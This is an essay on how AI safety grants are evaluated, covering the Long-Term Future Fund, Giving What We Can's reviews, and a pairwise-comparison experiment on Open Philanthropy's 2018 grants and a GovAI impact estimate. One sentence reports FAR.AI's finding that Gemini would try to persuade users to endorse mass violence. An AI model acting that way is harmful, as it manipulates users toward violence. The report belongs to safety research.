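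The LTFF's changing funding bar also makes its past grant decisions harder to interpret, because the same project could have been funded in 2022 and rejected in 2024 even if no one's expectations of it had changed.

The scores, like the confidence Habryka recorded in 2019, could still be used to test the managers' skill, by comparing the results of high-scoring projects with those of projects that barely passed. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the LTFF made more than 820 grants in its lifetime, worth just under $35 million, and a few hundred would be enough. The fund doesn't appear to have published such a comparison. Outsiders couldn't make one even with the scores, because some grants are secret. Bergal and colleagues report that 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million, asked for no public report in the 16 months to April 2023. *Long-Term Future Fund March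 2024 payout recommendations*, by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, reports that 13 more grantees asked for this in the following 11 months, and another 25 asked for anonymity.

### Giving What We Can's reviews

Giving What We Can, a nonprofit that encourages people to give and recommends where, reviewed the LTFF in 2023, along with a fund run by Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. It recommended both in *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* and gave each half the budget of its own fund for reducing catastrophic risks. It thought the LTFF had high-quality applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them, and plenty of room for more money. It wanted the LTFF to reply to applicants faster and keep more and better records of the reasoning behind grants, and attributed both problems mainly to the surge in applications.

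Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*, examined two of the fund's past grants in some depth. For one of them, Longview had forecast how the recipient would do on several key measures but had not comprehensively checked the results. Townsend checked them using public information and found that the recipient had performed at or above the forecasts. This tested Longview's judgement, but on only one grant. Longview said it now checks its forecasts only when it renews a grant. Recipients who do badly are less likely to seek another grant, so these checks probably miss many of Longview's worst forecasts.

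Unlike the LTFF, Longview had no standard metric of a grant's benefit and no fixed bar. It ranked its options informally and funded the best ones. Townsend came to think this was reasonable for a funder with few grants to compare. Longview's processes seemed to him to need less improvement than the LTFF's, but he didn't conclude that its grants were more cost-effective. He found no justifiable way to compare the two funds' cost-effectiveness.

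Townsend acknowledged the limits of the work. Giving What We Can had a conflict of interest, having started the Longview fund in 2022 and written its publicity. The researchers could see only some of the grants and had no deep expertise in the subject. They spent about ten researcher-days on each organisation, including planning and correspondence. At first they required that an evaluator reliably find the most cost-effective opportunities, but outside reviewers objected that nobody could claim to meet that standard. They instead asked whether there was a clearly better option, which wasn't a hard test to pass with only two funds examined in this area.

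No second review of the LTFF followed. *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* listed both funds among the next priorities, but both then announced that they were closing. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) explains that the 2023 verdict can't carry over to the LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new team and a different scope. GWWC approached eight evaluators it might review in 2026, and only one was ready, a Longview fund for nuclear weapons policy. It plans to review the Transformative AI Fund in early 2027, when the fund should have made some grants.

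### Funders' own retrospectives

During the 2024 dispute over the game, an LTFF manager agreed that the fund should publish more retrospective evaluations. The manager wrote that the fund had commissioned some but was "unhappy with the results". The manager didn't say who had done the work or what was wrong with it, though this would have helped later evaluators. The manager hoped to make a better attempt a priority for the second half of 2024 and listed areas to cover, including technical safety, governance and public communication. The fund doesn't seem to have published a retrospective before it closed.

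Open Philanthropy had shown much earlier that a funder can do this briefly. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, ran a competition for AI safety research, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to the prize money. In its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), Open Philanthropy tried to work out what its contribution had changed. The institute credited the competition with 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops. Open Philanthropy claimed only a small part in these, since the competition would have gone ahead without its money.

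Open Philanthropy's staff looked instead at the projects near the cut-off. About eight of the 37 winners had been below the bar when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Judging by their first-year reports, six of the eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. If the money paid for exactly those eight, each cost about $148,000, or $198,000 for each one that went fairly well. The staff admitted that the institute might have funded some of them anyway by trimming other grants. "Fairly well" is also vague, and the evidence came from the recipients. Still, the staff considered what would have happened without the grant, which most of the LTFF managers didn't do in their comments on the game. Howie Lempel, who had handled the grant, thought the benefits were worth the money but was less sure they were worth his time.

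Neither EA Funds nor Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) appears to have published anything comparable in 2025 or 2026 about past AI safety grants. When EA Funds announced the LTFF's successor, it called the LTFF "highly impactful" but gave no estimate of its impact. It has promised quarterly reports on the new fund that will include an impact assessment, and has asked donors to judge the fund by those reports. The first is due before the end of 2026.

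Other funders' reports have the same gap. *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), by Founders Pledge, describes five grants worth about $1.16 million. The largest, $500,000, went to the research group FAR.AI, which had found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence. Founders Pledge reports that Google then cut Gemini's compliance rate by more than 50 percentage points. FAR.AI achieved this unusually concrete result before the grant, and Founders Pledge does not estimate what the new money will achieve.

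### Whether AI safety could have a GiveWell

GiveWell, a charity evaluator, publishes detailed models of what donations to global health programmes achieve. Nicolae thought that many LTFF donors expected something similar. The game's evaluator emphatically told them not to, writing that no such analysis exists for work on the long-term future and that anyone who wants it should stick to global health charities. Another manager said that the average LTFF grant was about $40,000 and the average GiveWell grant over $5 million, more than a hundred times as much, so donors should expect at least as large a difference in effort. This is a good reason not to build an elaborate model for every small grant, but a weak one for a funder as large as Coefficient Giving to go without such models.

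In September 2025, Trazzi (2025) asked for public estimates, even rough ones, in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* His example was that $10 million to some organisation might lower extinction risk from AI by 0.01% to 0.1%. Read as percentage points, that is 1 to 10 basis points, or $1 million to $10 million per basis point. A funder willing to pay $100 million per basis point should give the money at either end of that range. But if the honest range were 0.001 to 10 basis points, the cost could be anything from $1 million to $10 billion per basis point, and the funder couldn't use the estimate to decide.

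Michael Dickens, who builds such models, thought the wide range was more realistic because an estimator would have to make up several inputs, readers would disagree about them, and changing them would radically change the result. He nevertheless thought people should make more of these estimates. One of his own models supports both opinions. He had estimated the value of AnimalHarmBench, a test of how AI models treat animal welfare, using some inputs he described as extremely made-up. A little over two hours after he mentioned it, Artūrs Kaņepājs replied that the real cost had been about $30,000, roughly a tenth of what Dickens had assumed. Cost is normally the easiest input to get right, and correcting it alone would make the project look about ten times as cost-effective. But Dickens got the correction because he had published the number.

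Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and had earlier worked at GiveWell, said that an AI safety estimate may be out of date before many donors have used it, and that better data wouldn't solve this. Research areas go in and out of fashion within a few years, and an election can ruin the prospects of a group that works with one party. GiveWell can rely on studies that took many years to complete. She also thought fewer small and medium-sized donors would act on AI safety estimates than on GiveWell's.

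A member of Longview's staff replied that Longview does use cost-effectiveness estimates when it advises people who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety. It doesn't publish them in full, so outsiders can't correct its inputs as Kaņepājs corrected Dickens's. Austin Chen of Manifund thought that Longview and Open Philanthropy had little reason to publish, because they would get their funding either way and published estimates would only expose them to criticism. He added that it takes a thick skin to criticise people in such a tight-knit field. Manifund later published estimates for AI safety videos, but in April 2026 Chen said it had no others on the way.

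Neel Nanda suggested a more limited product, an estimate of what an extra million dollars would do under a stated set of assumptions, repeated for several worldviews. This seems the most promising proposal. Two donors who disagree about how soon dangerous AI will arrive could still agree on what follows from each date, though not on a single cost per basis point. It would also be more work. The blogger Larks reviewed AI safety organisations every year until 2021 without concrete impact measures. Even so, in the discussion of *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* (Eevee, 2023), Larks described the reviews as a huge amount of somewhat painful work, and had never been sure how many people they helped.

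### What evaluation would cost

In the discussion of the game, Gooen guessed that 2% to 8% of the LTFF's budget would be reasonable to spend on evaluating its grants, though he doubted that funders would like it. His own institute did such work. Another commenter suggested 2%, which at $1 million of grants a year would give an outside evaluator $60,000 to review three years of grants. The commenter thought this would pay for four to six months of work by a very competent person.

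Over the LTFF's lifetime, 2% to 8% would have come to between $700,000 and $2.8 million, or roughly $850 to $3,400 per grant. At about $75 an hour, the pay the second commenter had in mind, that would cover 11 to 46 hours per grant. Eleven hours is enough to read the application and progress reports, interview the recipient and write a page, but not to estimate an effect on existential risk. Even 46 hours probably isn't enough for that. Giving What We Can's ten researcher-days would cost about $6,000 at the same rate, less than 0.1% of what the LTFF granted in the year from March 2022.

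A fund that spends 5% of its money on evaluation has 95% left for grants, so those grants must become about 5.3% better on average to make up for it. A fund that spends 8% needs an improvement of about 8.7%. Improvements of that size are plausible if the evaluator finds a category of grants that rarely succeed, but less plausible if most of the fund's value comes from one or two very successful grants, because reviewing the failures won't help much in finding the next success.

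A full review of every grant is therefore hard to justify, but a quick check on whether grantees delivered is not. One commenter proposed emailing each grantee a form showing what they had promised and asking what they had done, with random audits to keep them honest. Another didn't trust self-assessment but would have welcomed even a cursory outside check on whether each project had happened at all. The LTFF already collected six-monthly reports, and one of its managers offered to compare them with Nicolae's list of bad grants. Most of the work would have been tabulating the reports.

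The fund's old records are, if anything, more useful now that it has closed. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund's departing head described its track record as mostly a reflection of "particular people's judgement", and those people are still choosing grants. Some of them are taking part in Lightcone Commons, a platform Habryka started, which expects to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round. It normally charges a 2% evaluator fee, which would be $300,000 to $500,000 for that round. Evaluators rank the projects, and each funder decides which evaluators to follow and how much weight to give them. Funders choosing evaluators would want to know how each former LTFF manager's earlier picks had turned out.

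## Comparing Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants in pairs

A ratio shows how much more good one grant did than another, which a fund manager's score can't. To estimate a ratio, an evaluator doesn't have to measure either grant in researchers or basis points. Sempere's *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* (September 2022) reported six researchers' attempts to estimate such ratios for nine grants.

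### Earlier trials at QURI

The experiment used a web app that Sempere had built the year before and described in *Simple comparison polling to create utility functions* (Sempere, 2021). The app shows two items, and the user enters how many times as valuable the first is as the second. The app chooses the pairs by merge sort, a standard procedure for putting a list in order. For nine items, merge sort needs at most 21 of the 36 possible pairs.

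Sempere preferred comparing pairs to the simpler method of comparing everything with one reference item, because pairs reveal contradictions. Someone may think that A is twice as valuable as B, and B ten times as valuable as C, but also that A is 100 times as valuable as C. The first two answers imply that A is worth 20 Cs, so one can conclude only that A is worth roughly 20 to 100 Cs.

In an earlier group trial, six researchers used the app to value 15 pieces of writing, from a comment on a forum post to Claude Shannon's paper that founded information theory. They contradicted themselves a good deal. For example, three of Misha Yagudin's answers, multiplied together, implied that one document was 400 times as valuable as another, but he had put the ratio at 33 when he compared the two directly. One researcher rated the best document about a hundred thousand times as valuable as the worst,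 while another put the ratio between best and worst at several trillion. Some participants were also unsure what Sempere meant by "value". He had hoped to turn the pooled answers into a unit of research value, but decided he first needed better ways of asking.

For the grants, Sempere defined value more carefully, let participants enter ranges, and added a discussion. Yagudin, Gooen, Gavin Leech and Jaime Sevilla took part again, joined by Daniel Filan and an anonymous participant. Sempere chose friends and colleagues who already knew something about the grants, because others would have needed too much time to read up on them.

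### The grants and the question

The nine grants were all those above $10,000 that Open Philanthropy's database listed under AI risk for 2018. They came to about $4.14 million.

| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | AI safety research | $1,145,000 |
| Open Phil AI Fellowship | Doctoral students in machine learning | $1,135,000 |
| Ought | General support | $525,000 |
| University of Oxford | Research on the global politics of AI | $429,770 |
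| Wilson Center | Seminars on AI policy | $400,000 |
| Michael Cohen and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov | Scholarships | $159,000 |
| MIRI | Retraining programme for AI safety | $150,000 |
| AI Impacts | General support | $100,000 |
| Stanford University | Research on machine learning security | $100,000 |

The size of the fellowship grant is uncertain. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists $1,135,000 for seven students, the figure Sempere used, while Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists $1,245,000, with a note that tuition costs and exchange rates could change. Using the higher figure would lower the fellowship's value per dollar by 9%, which is far smaller than the participants' disagreements.

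Sempere asked participants to estimate the relative, ex post, counterfactual value of each grant. He specified the grant rather than the project because some projects could have found money elsewhere. He chose ex post value because people who know how a project turned out find it hard to reconstruct what they would have expected beforehand. He avoided Shapley values because he considered them hard to estimate. He asked them to ignore cost, since anyone could divide by the size of the grant later.

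Sempere couldn't remember telling the participants whether their ranges should describe a grant's actual value or its expected value. Suppose a participant thought a research grant had a 20% chance of producing 100 units of good and otherwise produced nothing. A range for its actual value should run from 0 to 100. But its expected value is 20, and a participant confident in the inputs might enter "15 to 25". Many of the ranges were narrow, and Sempere thought this confusion might be part of the reason.

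The Oxford grant also shows how hard it is to measure the effect of a single grant. It supported Allan Dafoe's group, which became GovAI, and Open Philanthropy notes that it had already funded the same work in 2017, when Dafoe was at Yale. If the group needed both grants to get going, dividing the value of its work by the 2018 grant alone overstates the value per dollar.

### From pairs to a final guess

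The participants first spent 10 to 30 minutes reading about the grants, using a briefing Sempere had written. They then valued all nine grants in two ways, which took another 20 to 40 minutes.

The participants compared the grants both in the app and with a hierarchical tree. In the tree, they compared each grant with a reference grant of the same kind, then compared the reference grants with a year of work by Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher. Some also estimated how much such a year reduces existential risk, and one estimated 0.03%, or 3 basis points. On that estimate, a grant worth a tenth of a Christiano year would reduce existential risk by 0.3 basis points.

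The tree takes fewer comparisons than the app and can't contain contradictions, because only one path connects any two grants. This also makes errors harder to notice. If someone misjudges the value of a reference grant relative to a year of Christiano's work, the estimates for every grant in that category are off by the same factor, and no other comparison reveals the mistake.

Sempere then showed the participants their two sets of results and asked for a best guess. About a month later he held a one-hour discussion in which they went through the grants one by one and explained their disagreements. Afterwards they made a new guess by dividing roughly 100 units of value among the nine grants. Some found this easier than comparing pairs, and one had called the tree painful to fill in. Before the discussion, one researcher had used only the app. Another missed the discussion and read the notes.

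### One researcher's comparisons

The app's public code repository contains 20 comparisons by Sevilla, with a short reason for each. For example, he judged the Wilson Center seminars to be "1 to 10" times as valuable as the Stanford grant, since neither seemed to have led to much.

The app treats "1 to 10" as a lognormal distribution with that 90% interval. The median is the square root of 1 × 10, or 3.16. The standard deviation of the logarithm is ln(10) divided by 3.29, or 0.70, because a 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide. The mean of a lognormal is its median multiplied by e^(0.70²/2), or 1.28, so the mean is 4.04. The app stores this mean as the ratio between the two grants and uses it to sort them.

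Sevilla thought that AI Impacts was "50 to 200" times as valuable as Ought, a mean of 109. He put the Oxford grant at 20 to 100 times AI Impacts, which the app recorded as 39.7. Multiplying the two makes Oxford about 4,300 times as valuable as Ought, but when he compared Oxford with Ought directly, he answered "100 to 1000", a mean of 404. The first figure is almost 11 times the second. His answers conflict even when his ranges are taken into account, because if the errors in the first two comparisons are independent, their ranges imply a 90% interval of about 1,500 to 13,000, which is entirely above the range he entered for Oxford and Ought.

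This happened repeatedly. Sevilla compared every pair in 18 sets of three grants. In 17 of them, multiplying the ratio of the middle-ranked grant to the lowest by the ratio of the highest to the middle gives a larger number than his direct comparison of the highest and lowest. Part of the excess comes from using means, which are higher than the medians in most of the comparisons being multiplied. But none of his ranges goes above 1,000 either. If he was reluctant to enter larger numbers, his direct answers would understate the biggest differences, while multiplying smaller ratios would not.

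The app also distorts some consistent answers. Sevilla considered both the Oxford grant and the fellowship to be 100 to 1,000 times as valuable as Ought. The repository records this as "100 to 1000" for Oxford, with a mean of 404, and as 1/(0.001 to 0.01) for the fellowship, presumably because the app had shown that pair the other way round and he had entered a fraction. The app took the mean of the fraction, 0.00404, and then its reciprocal, 248. The two ranges are identical, with a median of 316, but Oxford came out 63% more valuable because of the order in which the app showed the grants.

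Ranking grants by means can even reverse a person's stated preference. Sevilla wrote that he valued the potential new hire from MIRI's retraining programme more than Ought's research. He put Ought at "0.1 to 5" times MIRI. The median of that range is 0.71, which agrees with his reason, but the mean is 1.43, so the app ranked Ought higher. The same happened at the top of the list. He put the scholarships at "0.01 to 10" times the Oxford grant, noting that Cohen's work was harder to replace but that GovAI was doing more. The median is 0.32, which favours Oxford by about three to one, but the mean is 2.87, and the app ranked the scholarships first.

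### Turning ratios into values

To turn 20 ratios into nine values, the program finds every path between two grants that only goes up or only goes down the ranking, and multiplies the ratios along each one, as Sempere describes in *Utility Tools*. There are four such paths from Ought to Oxford. The direct path gives 404, the one through AI Impacts 4,300, the one through the fellowship 8,100, and the one through both about 50,000. The web app's quick method takes the geometric mean of the four figures (the fourth root of their product), which is about 5,200, or 13 times the ratio Sevilla gave when he compared the two grants directly.

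Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, proposed a better method. He assumed that the logarithm of each stated ratio equals the difference between the logarithms of the two true values, plus a random error:

ln(stated ratio) = ln(value of A) − ln(value of B) + error

Linear regression then finds the values that minimize the sum of the squared errors. Using only Ought, AI Impacts and Oxford, with the same three recorded means, it estimates that Oxford is about 890 times as valuable as Ought. It gives the direct comparison twice the weight of the route through AI Impacts, because that route contains two errors instead of one. A geometric mean of the two estimates weights them equally and gives about 1,300.

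The estimated values of Sevilla's grants depend heavily on the method. A file in the repository gives results from a slower procedure, which takes each grant in turn as the unit and pools the full distributions from all the paths. The table compares the means from that procedure with the values from Moss's regression, which was fitted to the medians of Sevilla's 20 ranges. Ought is worth 1 in both columns.

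| Grant | Pooled paths | Regression on medians |
|---|---|---|
| Scholarships | 23,400 | 170 |
| Oxford | 12,400 | 1,100 |
| Fellowship | 1,360 | 160 |
| AI Impacts | 156 | 38 |
| Ought | 1 | 1 |
| MIRI | 0.73 | 3.5 |
| Berkeley | 0.010 | 0.39 |
| Wilson Center | 0.0038 | 0.53 |
| Stanford | 0.0007 | 0.13 |

In the pooled column, the best grant is 34 million times as valuable as the worst, although Sevilla never entered a number above 1,000. Long paths of comparisons multiply several uncertain ratios, and a few enormous products dominate the mean. In the file's own units, the scholarships have a mean of 1.48 million, far above their 90% interval of about 8 to 330,000. Oxford has a lower mean than the scholarships even though both ends of its interval are higher.

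The regression reduces the ratio between the best and worst grants to about 8,200. It puts Oxford first with 75% of the total value and moves MIRI above Ought, which fits Sevilla's reasons. His answers typically differ from the fitted values by a factor of about 2.8. That is decent for judgements spread over four orders of magnitude, but too imprecise to rank the scholarships against the fellowship, or the Wilson Center against Berkeley.

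Moss developed the method on the earlier trial with 15 documents and judged its results more favorably than Sempere had. For five of the six researchers, the typical error was a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. Leech's was about 9, but fell to 2.4 when Moss removed four outlying answers. The six researchers' agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which impressed Moss. Agreement should be easier on those documents than on the grants, though, because the documents included both a forum comment and the founding paper of a field.

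He also advised people not to try to be consistent. Someone who calculates an answer from an earlier one adds no information and makes the result depend on the order of the questions. For the same reason, he saw no statistical need for merge sort or any other procedure that prevents circular judgements, such as rating A above B, B above C, and C above A.

### What the six researchers concluded

The 90% intervals a participant gave using the app and the tree often didn't overlap at all, even though the participant had estimated the same grant both ways in a single sitting of well under an hour. This greatly surprised Sempere, who had expected each person's two sets of estimates to be roughly compatible. Well-calibrated intervals would rarely fail to overlap, so either the ranges were much too narrow or the two methods were measuring different things. The app's arithmetic probably made the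 mismatch worse.

In their best guesses, many of the researchers gave most of the value to one grant, and the group widely saw a tail of grants as close to worthless. Before the discussion, researcher 4 assigned 71% of the total to the Oxford grant and 21.2% to the scholarships, leaving 7.8% for the other seven. The pattern fits the heavy-tailed distribution that Habryka had expected for the LTFF, although people who already believe in heavy tails may be more inclined to give estimates like these.

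These percentages refer to whole grants, so large grants have an advantage. Researcher 4 considered the Oxford grant 3.3 times as valuable as the scholarships, but it cost 2.7 times as much. Per $100,000, Oxford scores 16.5 and the scholarships 13.3, so Oxford is only 1.24 times as cost-effective. A modest change in Researcher 4's estimates could reverse that order. The other seven grants together cost $3.56 million and score 0.22 per $100,000, about a 75th of Oxford's figure. This second gap is more useful to a funder because it would remain even if the estimate were off by a factor of 2.8 or even 10.

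After the discussion, the six intervals for each grant mostly overlapped. The scale was such that the nine grants add up to about 100. For the first grant in Sempere's table, apparently Oxford, the narrowest interval was "48 to 90" and the widest "0.1 to 1000". One, "−16 to 54", went below zero, and the other three began between 20 and 41 and ended between 124 and 233. All six include the range from 48 to 54, but this is weak evidence of agreement because one interval covers four orders of magnitude. The person who wrote "−16 to 54" thought the grant might have done harm, while the one who wrote "48 to 90" was nearly sure that it accounted for about half of all the value or more.

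It is also hard to tell how much the discussion changed anyone's views, because Sempere accidentally collected means before it and medians after it. If "0.1 to 1000" describes a lognormal distribution, the median is 10 and the mean is about 500, so that participant's figure could have fallen by a factor of 50 without any change of mind.

### Why the estimates came together

Sempere considered the agreement a weak sign that the final numbers were accurate. People's estimates should converge when they share what they know, and the participants had an hour to do so. But he acknowledged that social pressure could have the same effect. Estimates would converge whether the group deferred to its best-informed member, which would improve them, or to its most confident member, which might not.

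Sempere's briefing may have pushed all the participants in the same direction. It summarised the nine grants and included some of his own opinions, which some participants complained about and others found useful. Sempere wasn't very worried, and compared it to giving forecasters a base rate (how often similar events have happened in the past). Eli Lifland, who had commented on a draft, disagreed. He would want forecasters to find their own base rate, and pointed out that Sempere naturally thought the briefing was accurate because the opinions in it were his. Lifland seems right. Agreement among six people who have read the same assessment is weaker evidence than agreement among six who worked separately, and nobody can tell how much weaker.

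Sempere suggested having a second group, or one person with good judgement, value the grants independently. That would be the obvious test, but he didn't do it. If he repeated the exercise, he would first give people only facts and sources, then let them read his opinions after they had made their own estimates.

The participants had doubts too. One called the results "clearly mediocre" and the numbers questionable, including their own, because hardly anyone had tried to value such projects before. They were still enthusiastic about relative values but wanted far more data, such as a table of everything a programme's grantees had produced, with comments from others in their field. Another ended up sceptical of comparing pairs. They had been very surprised by their own aggregated estimates, and thought that participants later agreed because they used common sense when moving points between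 grants. If so, the pairwise method contributed little to the final figures, and its main benefit may have been to make everyone think about the grants for half an hour.

### Harmful and worthless grants

The participants disagreed about the extent to which grants could have negative value. For instance, a fellowship for machine learning students could do harm if it sped up AI more than it made AI safer. Sempere hadn't planned for negative values when he chose to combine estimates with geometric means.

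Sempere wrote that negative estimates "wrought havoc" with his aggregates, especially where one grant had both positive and negative estimates. The geometric mean of 2 and 8 is 4, the square root of their product. The product of −2 and 8 is −16, which has no real square root. The product of −2 and −8 is 16, so the formula turns two estimates of harm into a benefit of 4. Moss's regression wouldn't have helped, because negative numbers have no real logarithms. Pooling whole distributions works with negative values but is slow. The top grant in Sevilla's results file took an hour and a half to compute, even though it had no negative values.

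Worthless grants cause a similar problem. Sempere meant a grant with no effect to count as zero, but no finite ratio can express how much more valuable a useful grant is than one worth zero. A participant who thinks that the Stanford grant achieved nothing has to type an arbitrary large number, such as 500 or 50,000. Dividing 100 units among the grants avoids this, since people can write zero or a negative number.

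The fellowship row of the published table contains errors that are probably related. A commenter noticed that the pooled interval started at −73, although the lowest figure in any individual interval was −2.4. Pooling estimates shouldn't produce a lower bound so far below all of them. Researcher 3 also had an interval of "250 to 320" but a median of 35, which is impossible because a median must lie inside its own 90% interval. The published fellowship figures are therefore unreliable unless checked against the individual answers.

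### Ranges or single numbers

In the same discussion, one reader thought Sempere should have asked for a single expected value for each grant instead of a range. The reader said that ranges slowed participants down and led to mistakes, and had mostly looked at the single figures anyway. The reader also found it unclear what the ranges meant. For example, if a line of research had an 80% chance of being misguided and useless, the reader didn't know whether a participant should multiply the whole range by 0.2 or enter a wide range with most of its weight near zero.

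Sempere replied that either could be right, depending on whether one wants the expected value or the spread of possible outcomes. He defended ranges because they can show disagreements that single numbers don't, and because a funder can use them to calculate the value of further research on a grant. The reader then suggested asking people, before a grant is made, for a range for the value they will later assign to it. Such a range has a clear meaning and could be checked against the single number they give later.

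Moss also doubted that ranges were worth asking for, because the contradictions in a person's answers already show how uncertain they are. In this experiment, the case for single numbers looks stronger. The ranges caused the gap between 404 and 248 and put the scholarships above Oxford in Sevilla's ranking. They were also too narrow to cover the difference between the results one person got from two methods. A program that used medians would have avoided the first two problems, but the ranges would still have been too narrow.

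### Hours per grant

Sempere estimated that the experiment took 20 to 40 hours in total across everyone involved, including himself, or 2.6 to 4.9 hours for each of the nine grants. (The per-grant range implies a total of 23 to 44 hours, so he evidently rounded the total.) At the $75 an hour mentioned in the discussion of the LTFF, each evaluation cost about $200 to $370, less than 0.1% of the average grant in the experiment. The same amount would be 0.5% to 0.9% of a $40,000 grant, which is typical of the LTFF.

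He hoped to cut the time to an hour per grant. Even at the existing pace, he calculated, the equivalent of between half and two full-time workers could cover the 300 to 1,000 grants that he thought effective altruist funders made each year. Ranking all the grants in one list would be impractical, since merge sort can need nearly 2,200 comparisons for 300 grants. He proposed splitting the grants into groups and then comparing the best grant from each.

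The comparisons were quick only because the evaluators already knew the recipients. All nine grants went to universities, established organisations or researchers whose work was public. No six people know 300 small grants that well, and they couldn't look up the recipients of the LTFF's anonymous grants. Lifland was more interested in thorough evaluations of whole organisations than in extending shallow ones to every grant. Sempere recommended the method for quick, low-stakes evaluations and for finding disagreements. For important decisions, he preferred to model the path to impact explicitly, as he did in rough form for GovAI in the same post.

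### Later work

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on longtermist or AI safety grants since 2022. QURI moved on to a different way of recording such values. In *Relative Value Functions*, Gooen proposed a table giving the value of every item in terms of every other. Estimators write a program to fill it in instead of comparing each pair by hand. For example, two similar conferences get a narrow range relative to each other, as do two forum posts, and a single broad comparison links conferences to posts. The narrow ranges would be lost if all items were first converted to a common unit and the program didn't track the errors that similar items share.

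One commenter expected such tables to contain contradictions, as when a person values an apple and a banana at five cherries each but would swap one apple for two bananas. The reply was that a program can easily keep the table consistent. But this removes the contradictions, and with them the warning that Sempere had wanted pairwise comparisons to provide in 2021. Sevilla's table would have looked consistent if he had compared each grant only with its neighbour in the ranking.

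Others have asked AI safety grantmakers for ratios between kinds of results, without evaluating particular grants. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* measured value in extra technical alignment researchers from a training programme. The median answer was that $1 million in the hands of a good grantmaker was worth eight such researchers, or $125,000 each, but answers varied so widely that the author warned against trusting the figure. A funder could use such a ratio to compare grants if someone first estimated how many researchers each grant produced.

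The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on the long-term future, uses numerical judgements in its grant decisions. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports that the fund's advisers and its funder estimated the marginal utility of giving to each organisation, and that the resulting recommendations came to about $34 million. These estimates predict the value of additional funding, so they don't show what earlier grants achieved.

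Pairwise comparison has been used on a larger scale outside AI safety. In *deepfunding jury analysis*, kronosapiens (2025) examined votes on how much software projects had contributed to Ethereum, a blockchain platform. In one part of the exercise, 21 jurors made 209 comparisons among 144 projects. Linking that many projects takes at least 143 comparisons, which leaves at most 66 that could reveal a contradiction, and those are spread across the 21 jurors. Jurors also couldn't enter multipliers above 1,024, so they couldn't record a judgment that one project mattered 10,000 times as much as another.

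## Multiplying along a path to impact: GovAI and ALLFED

A ratio between two grants doesn't show whether either was worth its cost. To find out, an evaluator can list the steps by which money might lower existential risk, estimate the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. The last factor is usually how much the risk falls if all the earlier steps happen. The product is an absolute reduction in risk, which the evaluator can compare with the cost.

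The product covers only the path the evaluator wrote down. If an organisation could also do good in another way, the evaluator has to estimate that path separately and add it, or the total will understate the organisation's value. The estimate will be too high if the evaluator leaves out a step on a path, because that treats the step as certain.

### The chain for GovAI

Sempere made an estimate of this kind for GovAI in his 2022 post on the pairwise experiment. He took the path from GovAI's account of how its work might help, which he found unusually clear. On this path, GovAI lowers the risk by improving how DeepMind, Google's London-based AI company, handles the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He first made single guesses, then replaced them with ranges. The last column of the table is based on treating each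 range as the 90% interval of a lognormal distribution cut off at 100%, as his code did.

| Step | Single guess | Range | Mean of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds AGI before 2030 | 12% | 1% to 30% | 9.0% |
| If so, it happens in Britain | 30% | 10% to 50% | 25% |
| If so, DeepMind is the builder | 90% | 80% to 100% | 89% |
| GovAI's effect on the chance of a good outcome | 5 points (50% to 55%) | 0.1 to 10 points | 2.6 points |
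| Product | 16.2 basis points | | 5.2 basis points |

Neither product matches the figure printed in the post. The single guesses give 0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.00162, or 16.2 basis points. Sempere printed exactly half that, 8.1, probably because he also multiplied by the initial 50%. He shouldn't have, because the rise from 50% to 55% is already the whole effect. (The printed figure would be right if GovAI raised the chance by 5% of its value, from 50% to 52.5%.) For the ranges, he printed 52 basis points, ten times the correct mean. Random sampling can't produce an error that large, so a misplaced decimal point seems more likely. A few lines later he used 72 without explaining the change.

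The corrections also reverse the reported effect of switching from single guesses to ranges. Sempere wrote that the switch raised his estimate about sixfold, but it cut the estimate to about a third. When the factors are independent, the mean of their product equals the product of their means, so switching to ranges changes the expected value only if the ranges' means differ from the single guesses. They differed here mainly because Sempere changed his mind about GovAI's effect while writing the range for it.

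The ranges do show how uncertain the estimate is. The product has a median of about 1.1 basis points and a 90% interval of roughly 0.06 to 21, so the single-guess answer of 16.2 is near the top of Sempere's range. GovAI's effect accounts for 60% of the variance on a logarithmic scale, so an evaluator with one more day to spend on this chain should spend it on that effect. The date of AGI accounts for 33%, its location for 7%, and whether DeepMind builds it for almost none.

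Sempere liked this method because its parts are explicit and other people can challenge them. The errors partly support his view, since anyone with a calculator can find the first one, while the flaws in the pairwise results took much more work to trace. But someone still has to check the calculations, and Lifland, who quoted the whole chain, disputed its optimism but not its arithmetic.

### The price of a basis point

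To judge whether GovAI was worth funding, Sempere multiplied his 72 basis points by $100 million to $1 billion per basis point and got $7.2 billion to $72 billion. The correct products are $1.6 billion to $16 billion for the single guesses and $520 million to $5.2 billion for the ranges. He didn't state GovAI's budget, but said it was much lower than his figures, and it must be far below the corrected ones too. He concluded that GovAI looked like an outstanding opportunity if the estimate was right, and this still holds after a correction by a factor of 14. But this supports his conclusion less than it seems to, because nearly all of the result comes from two guesses.

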